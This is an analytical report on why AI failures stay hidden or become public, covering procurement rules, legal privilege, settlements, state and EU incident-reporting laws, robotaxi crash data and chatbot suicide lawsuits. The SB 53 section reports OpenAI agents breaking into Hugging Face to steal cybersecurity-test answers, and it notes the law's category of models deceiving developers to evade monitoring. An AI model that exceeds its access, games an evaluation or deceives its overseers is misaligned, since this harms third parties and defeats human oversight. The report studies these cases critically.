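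These documents mainly show what agencies allowed. A waiver means a use went ahead without one of the usual safeguards. Neither memorandum requires an agency to list the tools it tested and rejected, so a veterans' hospital that found four unit errors in a trial could turn the tool down without publishing anything. The 2024 inventories let agencies mark a use as retired, but an agency may retire a tool because its contract ran out or a cheaper tool came along.

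Britain's central government relies more on publication than on a fixed set of tests. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments to describe tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, including how staff oversee them and their known risks. Another buyer could learn a lot from a full record. But *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2025) found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. With so few, a buyer could hardly tell from a missing record whether a department had rejected a tool, never considered it or not done the paperwork.

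It is therefore hard to establish how many AI uses procurement stops. When the White House (2025) announced the two memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". He was promoting a new policy, and he didn't say how many projects were delayed or distinguish tools that failed a test from tools that were only slow to be approved.

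### Buyers also select for origin, price and permitted uses

A tool can lose a contract for reasons unrelated to how often it fails. M-25-22 directs agencies to maximise their use of American AI and to avoid depending on a single vendor. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of the new clause, defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Agencies may have good reasons for such preferences, but because of them, a supplier's absence from federal work provides little evidence about its reliability.

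#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI developer Anthropic, a supplier to the Pentagon, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a divided federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

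The government's concern is real for any buyer. For example, the 12 hospitals would worry about a supplier that could change the dosing tool while they were using it. But the concern applies to every developer that keeps control of its model, so it does not by itself explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The disagreement over permitted uses explains that better.

The dispute also matters for purchases outside the Pentagon. GSA's first draft came directly after the government's break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA had dropped that wording by June. If it had stayed, a developer that considered its model too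 unreliable for some lawful use would have had trouble preventing the government from trying that use.

#### Chinese open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs call Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use the Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

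GSA's clause exempts fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, from its foreign-control requirements, but it does not exempt models with only public weights. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

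A ban would probably keep failures of Chinese models out of federal records without changing how safe the models are. Private companies would still use them, often without a contract with the developer, and so would have no right to be told when someone finds a fault. The developer also does not see what happens on computers it does not run unless a user reports it.

### Who hears about a failed trial

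Suppose 100 hospitals consider the dosing tool. Ninety run it on their own past orders, find unit errors and refuse it. The other ten watch the vendor's demonstration and buy it. The 90 have protected their patients, but the most useful evidence about the tool is in their procurement files, and only the ten buyers can now add failures to the public record.

The vendor may know about all 90 trials, but federal purchasing rules do not require it to warn the ten hospitals. Neither current OMB memorandum requires a vendor to tell other customers about a failure, and the notices in GSA's clause, as Will and Wiley describe it, go to the government. The current memoranda replaced OMB's 2024 memoranda and do not repeat the earlier requirement that contractors report serious AI incidents to agencies.

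Federal agencies can share information somewhat more widely within the government. Under M-25-22, a contract must not forbid an agency from sharing test results internally, and OMB ordered a shared collection of purchasing advice that only the executive branch can see. One veterans' hospital could therefore warn another about a unit error, but a nearby private hospital might not hear about it.

Private contracts may contain broader duties, but most are confidential, so nobody can count how many do. Vendors have a commercial reason to resist such terms, since each warning could lose them a sale. A single hospital is unlikely to have the bargaining power to insist on them, and the other customers who would benefit are not part of the negotiation.

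## Trace whether a failure would become public

A buyer that finds a fault while testing an AI system can keep it private. Once the system is in use, the people it harms can also make a failure public, though there are more ways for a failure to stay out of public view.

Suppose a state pays a private contractor to run its housing benefit. The contractor uses an AI agent, bought from a vendor, to read applicants' pay slips, work out their income and approve or refuse each claim. When a pay slip includes a one-off payment of back wages, the agent sometimes counts it as regular monthly income. Over six months the agent decides 20,000 claims and wrongly refuses 400 people.

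### How 400 refusals shrink to three

Each of the 400 gets a polite letter that cites the correct rule but the wrong income. The overall refusal rate rises from 28% to 30%, which a manager could easily attribute to the time of year. A supervisor checks 200 random decisions, which probably include about four wrong refusals. But she reads the agent's summary of each case instead of the pay slips, and the summaries make sense. This is a silent failure, meaning that nobody notices it because the output looks normal.

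Of the 400 applicants, 320 believe the letter or give up. The other 80 appeal, and staff correct every one of those decisions. The appeals form was written before the agent was introduced, so in 60 of these cases staff tick "income entered incorrectly", which later readers will take for a clerk's mistake.

An analyst notices the 20 remaining cases and calls the vendor, which adds a line to the agent's instructions that afternoon. This fixes the problem, so nobody opens an incident record or looks for the 320 people who never appealed. If the vendor doesn't keep the old instructions, nobody can rerun the claims to see what went wrong.

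| Point | Refusals still in view | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses the claim | 400 | – |
| The applicant appeals | 80 | 320 believed the letter or gave up |
| Staff record the agent as the cause | 20 | 60 went down as data-entry mistakes |
| The applicant threatens to sue | 3 | 17 got their money and moved on |
| A court decides the claim in public | 0 | All three settled |

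All 400 refusals have the same cause, so a proper investigation of any one of them could uncover the rest just by searching the logs for back pay. Whether the public hears of the other 397 therefore depends heavily on who investigates the three and what they write down.

### What legal privilege protects

One of the three applicants has lost her flat. When she threatens to sue, the contractor's lawyer takes charge of finding out what happened.

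American law lets the contractor withhold two kinds of material from her. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants whose help the lawyer needs to give it. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the lawyer hires an engineer to study the agent, the engineer's findings may fall under both.

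Neither rule protects the underlying facts. The applicant's lawyer can still demand the agent's logs, but she may have to work through 20,000 decisions without knowing what to look for. A two-page memo explaining that the agent misreads back pay would save her months, but the contractor may be able to withhold it.

The protection is uncertain because most investigations also have a business purpose. The contractor would want to repair its agent even if nobody sued. Courts therefore look at who hired the investigator, who supervised and paid for the work, and who received the results.

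*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes a case that changed how lawyers handle investigations of data breaches. In 2019 a thief took data on 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank's outside law firm directed the investigation, and the security company Mandiant wrote a full report on how the bank's defences had failed. The report went first to the law firm, then to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing. The court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, partly because it had Mandiant on retainer before the theft.

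### Investigators told not to write reports

To find out how such rulings affect investigations, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. They held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. At least two of the three researchers took part in each one. Early interviewees were uneasy about being recorded, so one researcher took notes instead. The researchers then sent every interviewee a summary of their findings and asked for corrections.

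None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report. About half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer obtained written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling, and went without them at least 75% of the time afterwards.

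When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped to write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted no written recommendations, since a client that received nine and carried out three would look negligent if one of the other six could have prevented the next attack. Some lawyers passed the recommendations on orally, and investigators complained that they got garbled.

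The lawyers were more willing to allow a written report when the client had taken good precautions, and less willing when its security was very poor or a lawsuit was likely. The surviving reports therefore overrepresent failures that happened despite good precautions, compared with failures that happened because there were hardly any.

Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. They also chose many interviewees from firms that specialise in cyberattacks and did not speak to in-house lawyers. The specialist firms, which get much of their work through insurers, were the most likely to forbid reports.

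The study did not cover AI failures, but some will probably be handled the same way. Trout and colleagues list cyber policies among those that contain most of insurers' silent AI coverage. According to one investigator in the privilege study, the emergency number on many cyber policies connects callers directly to a law firm. A contractor that calls this number about its benefits agent is likely to get the same advice as a hacked company. But no lawyer was involved in 17 of the 20 cases the analyst noticed, so privilege cannot explain why nobody heard of those.

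#### The reason for privilege

Lawyers can give sound advice only if their clients tell them the truth. If the contractor's engineers expect opposing lawyers to read every message, they may write less or not look very hard for the fault. The contractor might decide not to investigate at all, leaving it in place for the next 400 people.

The interviews give this argument some support. The Capital One ruling made privilege less reliable, and lawyers responded by having investigators write less. The customers who sued Capital One got their report, but later claimants may find that there is no report to request. Simply abolishing privilege could make the record worse.

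However, most interviewees in the study thought that companies ran security tests before an attack even though privilege rarely covers them, because the benefits far outweighed the legal risk. Lawyers did tone down some of the results. So the fear of disclosure seems to affect what people write more than whether they look for problems.

Much of the secrecy may also be unnecessary. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that the vast majority of cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit. They propose protecting the whole investigation, whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring the company to publish certain standard facts. For the benefits agent, the engineers' opinions would stay private, but the contractor would have to disclose how many people it had wrongly refused, and why. That would suit this case, because the 320 people who never appealed need to know about the fault but don't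 need the engineers' opinions of one another.

### Settlements and arbitration

Suppose each refusal cost the applicant $6,000 in benefits. The contractor could offer $15,000 to each of the three who threatened to sue, on condition that they keep the terms and the facts secret. That would cost $45,000, while paying all 400 applicants what they lost would cost $2.4 million. The contractor saves money by paying extra for silence, and an applicant who is behind on her rent has good reason to accept. Most people with a viable claim settle, though the airline passenger Jake Moffatt turned down a coupon and won in public.

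Nobody in this negotiation represents the other 397. The lawyer for the three has a duty to get the best result for her clients, and the threat of publicity may be the most valuable thing they can trade away.

Arbitration can keep the case out of court. A private decision-maker that both sides accept by contract hears the dispute, usually behind closed doors. The decision is usually unpublished and doesn't bind anyone in later cases. If the contractor's website made applicants agree to arbitrate, each might have to bring a separate claim for $6,000, which few lawyers would take. The contractor may also have to arbitrate its own claim against the vendor. The vendor could then lose, pay, and keep selling the same agent to other states that don't know about the failure.

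The state could require the contractor, as a term of the contract, to report errors and settlements to it. Public bodies often have to release their own records on request. Without this requirement, the applicants' complaints may stay in a private company's files, where a records request might not reach them.

### What the insurer learns

If the contractor has insurance, its insurer may pay the three applicants. But even the insurer's file may list the claim as "professional error, three claimants, $45,000" without mentioning AI.

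Insurers in the privilege study almost never received written material from the investigators they paid. Lawyers feared that sharing it would waive privilege, and some feared that the insurer would use it to refuse the claim or raise the premium. The lawyers preferred to answer factual questions by phone. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs.

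Insurers mostly accepted this. They would also have to pay if a client lost a lawsuit, so they shared the client's interest in secrecy, and a demanding insurer could lose customers. Practice was starting to change. One foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report, and another had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over every report. But one lawyer said that insurers asked for reports only on claims in the millions, so they would be unlikely to insist on one for a $45,000 claim.

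Even good data helps only one insurer if insurers don't share it. Three insurers might each pay a single claim over the same vendor's agent and see an isolated mistake, when their combined claims would show a pattern. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with private data from policyholders. Their precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and turned them into safety advice. They credit that advice with helping to cut deaths sharply.

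An insurer might object to pooling its claims data because the data gives it an advantage over competitors. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes so fast that old data soon loses its value. Their reply is fair, but pooling cannot add information that the claims files never contained. Insurers would first have to follow Trout and colleagues' other suggestion and require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. Those reports would still miss failures like this one, in which each claim is small.

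### Who has to report, and to whom

Reporting laws could bypass the lawyers and the insurer by requiring someone to tell the government about a failure. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws for AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the state laws.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What counts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | A state office, which publishes only totals |
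| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | The state |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | In force from the start of 2027 | Safety incidents with the most advanced models | The state |
| EU, AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest cases | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | National authorities |

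#### California

The wording of California's law is available from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI legislation. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. They must report any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
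- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the fourth kind of incident, which involves deception, can be a near miss, and it doesn't count if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

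The law covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. Cal OES, the state emergency office that runs the reporting system, offers a confidential portal for these summaries and incident reports on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

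The public cannot read the reports sent to California's emergency office, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. The office must instead produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information, starting on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, the state's register of official reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on that date and shows nothing filed. Johnson (2025) pointed out for the news site CalMatters that readers will not learn from the summary which models were involved. If it reports no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing went wrong or nothing was bad enough to count.

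Even a large attack can fall below the reporting threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for Mission Local, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the state emergency office said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is unsurprising, since three of the four definitions require actual harm, and the attack apparently did not cause harm of the required scale or kind.

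The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. A failure is harder to keep secret when it has an outside victim with its own technical staff, as this one did. If the agents had stolen the answers from another OpenAI server, the company might have been the only one to know.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

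#### New York and Illinois

New York's law sets a much shorter reporting deadline than California's. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The shorter deadline gets reports to the state sooner, but only for failures the law covers.

Illinois's audit requirement may let outsiders learn more. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can ask for the company's log of incidents it decided not to report. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors publish.

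#### The European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act is the only one of these duties that might apply to the 400 refusals. The Act classes AI that decides who gets essential public benefits as high-risk. An incident can count as serious if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically hurt. The provider, here the vendor, must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened. A deployer that identifies one must tell the provider and the authorities.

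But someone first has to recognize 400 misread pay slips as a possible breach of fundamental rights, and the vendor in the example saw them as a bug that took one line to fix. The article also does not require authorities to publish the reports, and the Act requires them to protect confidential information.

The duty has little practical effect yet. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed the rules for such systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits decisions and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

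#### What no one has to report

In the United States, none of the three state laws would require anyone to report the benefits agent's refusals. The laws don't apply to the contractor or the vendor because neither trained the model. The developer did train it, but it would not have to report the refusals because they killed nobody and came nowhere near causing a catastrophe. For the same reasons, the laws would not require reports of the shop's misquoted refund or the tenfold dose that a pharmacist catches in time. Other laws, such as the federal rules on reporting driverless car crashes, fill some of the gaps, but most ordinary failures by deployers, and nearly all near misses, stay private unless someone chooses to disclose them.

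Schwarcz and Wolff still think California was right to put reporting ahead of liability, because reports build up data that insurers and governments lack. The argument is good, but a law that covers only the rarest and worst events will produce that data very slowly, and will provide almost none on the small failures that come first.

### Who could still bring it out

People who see several refusals at once are best placed to expose a fault in the benefits agent. An applicant who receives one wrong letter may well assume that she filled in the form badly. A legal aid lawyer with five clients whose letters all count back pay as monthly income has evidence of a fault. So does a journalist who collects letters from readers, or a state auditor who compares a few hundred decisions with the original pay slips.

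Each of them needs something the contractor controls. The lawyer needs letters that show how the agent calculated the income, the journalist needs applicants who haven't signed away their right to speak, and the auditor needs the pay slips and the old version of the agent's instructions. If the contractor's letters give no figures, its settlements forbid disclosure and its vendor overwrites old instructions, the absence of publicly reported failures is weak evidence that the agent works.

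## Compare two releases: driverless cars and consumer chatbots

A company needed permits, insurance and years of tests before its driverless cars could carry passengers in California, but a company needed only a website and enough computers to offer a chatbot worldwide. Comparing the two releases gives a rough test of whether caution makes early failures small and instructive or hides failures until a large one happens.

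### A slow release, city by city

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles a year later and Austin, on a small scale, in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from IIHS, a research institute that car insurers fund. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and public use. Applicants must also show that they could pay a $5 million judgment, usually through insurance.

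Not every state had these filters. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no testing permit, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona, which did not require one. In March 2018, one of Uber's cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, but the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents whether or not anyone sues. The board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

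### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, ordered 108 companies to report crashes that involved automated driving. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) notes that before the order, the agency's sources of timely crash reports were limited and inconsistent. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes the order and its first amendment in August 2021, which made no substantive changes. A second amendment in May 2023 made some changes that the industry had sought.

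In 2025, some observers expected the new administration to repeal the order. The agency instead eased several of its duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires a report within five days if a crash does any of the following:

- kills someone or sends someone to hospital
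- involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user whom a vehicle strikes
- sets off an airbag
- leads to a tow, if the car has a fully automated system

For fully automated systems, companies file monthly reports on most other crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage, and on some that cause less. Before this amendment, a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot counted as a crash.

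Companies cannot easily avoid the order. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report a crash when the system handed control back just before the impact. Even an unverified news report or lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

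NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Anyone judging whether the same fault could cause a worse crash elsewhere would want all three.

The order also covers only crashes. If a driverless car enters a closed lane and comes close to workers but touches nothing, the order does not require the company to report it. Even so, the order covers far smaller failures than the state AI laws do.

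### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

By the next day, news reports had covered the crash but not the dragging. Cruise staff met regulators that day and played a video without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that staff had expected regulators to see the dragging for themselves in the video, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left the dragging out.

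The California DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and lost its chief executive.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

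Cruise left out the worst fact despite the reporting order, but the order made the omission punishable. The permits mattered even more, because the fines were trivial for General Motors, while the suspension took away Cruise's most important market in a day. Regulators can impose such a suspension only on companies that still need their permission to operate.

### Waymo's safety figures

Supporters of driverless cars most often cite a figure that Waymo publishes. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers in the same places at 3.77, so its own rate is 82% lower. Over that distance, this means 841 fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95% lower.

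Waymo made this comparison itself, using the crash reports it had filed under the federal order and police records of human crashes in the same cities. It adjusted the human rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. It also raised the rate because, by a federal estimate, people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.

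The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo's sensors record bumps that a human driver might never report. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between cities. The company publishes the identification numbers of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can check its work.

In an independent comparison, IIHS researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

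Waymo is the only company that voluntarily releases its mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the study, calls coding each crash from its written account "unsustainable" as the fleets grow.

Companies also label driverless crashes differently in the federal files. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo marks a driverless crash as having no operator, while Cruise marked its cars as having a remote one. A researcher who selects only crashes marked as having no operator for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined, so the count of driverless crashes omits every Cruise crash.

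Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. In Jang's data, at least 7.5% of the accounts of injury crashes did not mention the injury, although another field on the form recorded it. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model given only the companies' accounts identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in just seven of them.

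#### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on crash reports, because the injured party files them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

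The percentages are based on only nine property claims and two injury claims, so a few more would change them noticeably. Liability claims also leave out most crashes in which the other driver was at fault. But the insurer's count still includes claims that end in confidential settlements, and few other sources of data on AI failures include such cases.

Three methods with different weaknesses give similar answers, so there is a strong case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. The human rate in Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

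### The freeway failures of 2026

Waymo tested on freeways for years before it began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Six months later, its cars began driving into freeway sections closed for construction. A passenger's post from 19 May, reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), describes a car that drove through cones and away from the police.

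Waymo paused its freeway rides that month. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In its filing, Waymo described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. The freeway rides resumed at the end of July, after a software update.

The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

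California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the ban became public six days later. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall over closed lanes had no permanent remedy yet, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had finished the repair for it before filing.

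Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in closed lanes, so the crash-reporting order did not require it to report them. The incidents became public because passengers and other drivers saw them and could film them, the state could change Waymo's permit, and federal law requires a recall when a company finds a safety defect.

These events partly support the first expectation. The fault appeared without hurting anyone, in the few markets that had freeway rides, and California could stop those rides without stopping the others. But the warning in May did not lead to a lasting repair. Something similar may have happened with school buses. NHTSA is investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after the update.

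More than 200 million good miles on city streets did not show that the cars could recognise a closed freeway lane. For the hospital considering the dosing tool, a clean record on one ward is similarly weak evidence about another ward with different patients, drugs or ordering software.

### A fast release to the whole public

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users about two months later. Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. People signed up individually, so no procurement office ran a trial and no underwriter asked what they would use the chatbot for, which left the developers' own review as the only substantial filter.

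Consumer chatbots looked like low-stakes products because a person who wants help with an essay can ignore a bad answer. They became high-stakes when some users began to talk about suicide. That change required no new decision by the developer and no one's approval, whereas a robotaxi company has to ask for permission to enter a freeway.

#### The lawsuits

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son had become dependent on a Character.AI companion before his suicide that February. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

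Two more families, both in Texas, sued Character.AI in December 2024, one over a 17-year-old who had harmed himself. In September 2025, a Colorado family sued over a 13-year-old girl who had died in November 2023. She died before Garcia's son did, but the public learned of her death's connection to the app almost a year after learning of his. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, so there was no trial at which a jury might have seen the companies' internal documents.

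*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. In an amended complaint, they allege that in the year before he died, OpenAI weakened its instructions to the model about self-harm.

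OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can suggest a helpline many times and still continue a conversation that its developer should have designed it to end. A court would still have to decide whether a different design would have prevented his death.

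Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions.

Most of the detailed evidence in these early complaints came from the users' devices and accounts. Adam Raine's parents might never have connected his death with ChatGPT if he had deleted his conversations or if they had been unable to unlock his phone.

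#### What the companies changed

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced new safety features, including a notice that directs users to a suicide helpline. It later built a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later.

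The timing suggests that the suits, or the publicity around them, hastened these changes, although both companies may already have been working on some of them. California also passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. From July 2027, it will require operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but it does not require them to count the users who died.

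#### What nobody can calculate

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not measure how many of them later harmed themselves, or how many a conversation helped.

A count of deaths among users would not settle the matter either. Roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered that number by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths, and the lawsuits could look the same in both cases.

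### The two histories side by side

| | Driverless cars | Consumer chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the first serious harm | None for Uber's test car, and a fleet of about 950 when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | Millions for Character.AI, and hundreds of millions for ChatGPT |
| Time from harm to public knowledge | About a day for a crash, 22 days for the fact that Cruise left out | From four and a half months (Raine) to 22 months (the Colorado case) |
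| Quality of the denominator | Good for Waymo on city streets, missing for other companies | Poor: numbers of users and risky conversations, with no rate of harm |
| Who disclosed it | Witnesses, police, companies under a duty to report, and regulators | Mostly bereaved families and their lawyers |
| What changed | Suspended permits, recalls and a freeway ban | Helpline notices, parental controls and limits on minors |

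The delays given for chatbots are probably underestimates, because they come only from cases in which a family found the conversations and sued. There are no figures for cases in which the family never looked at the phone.

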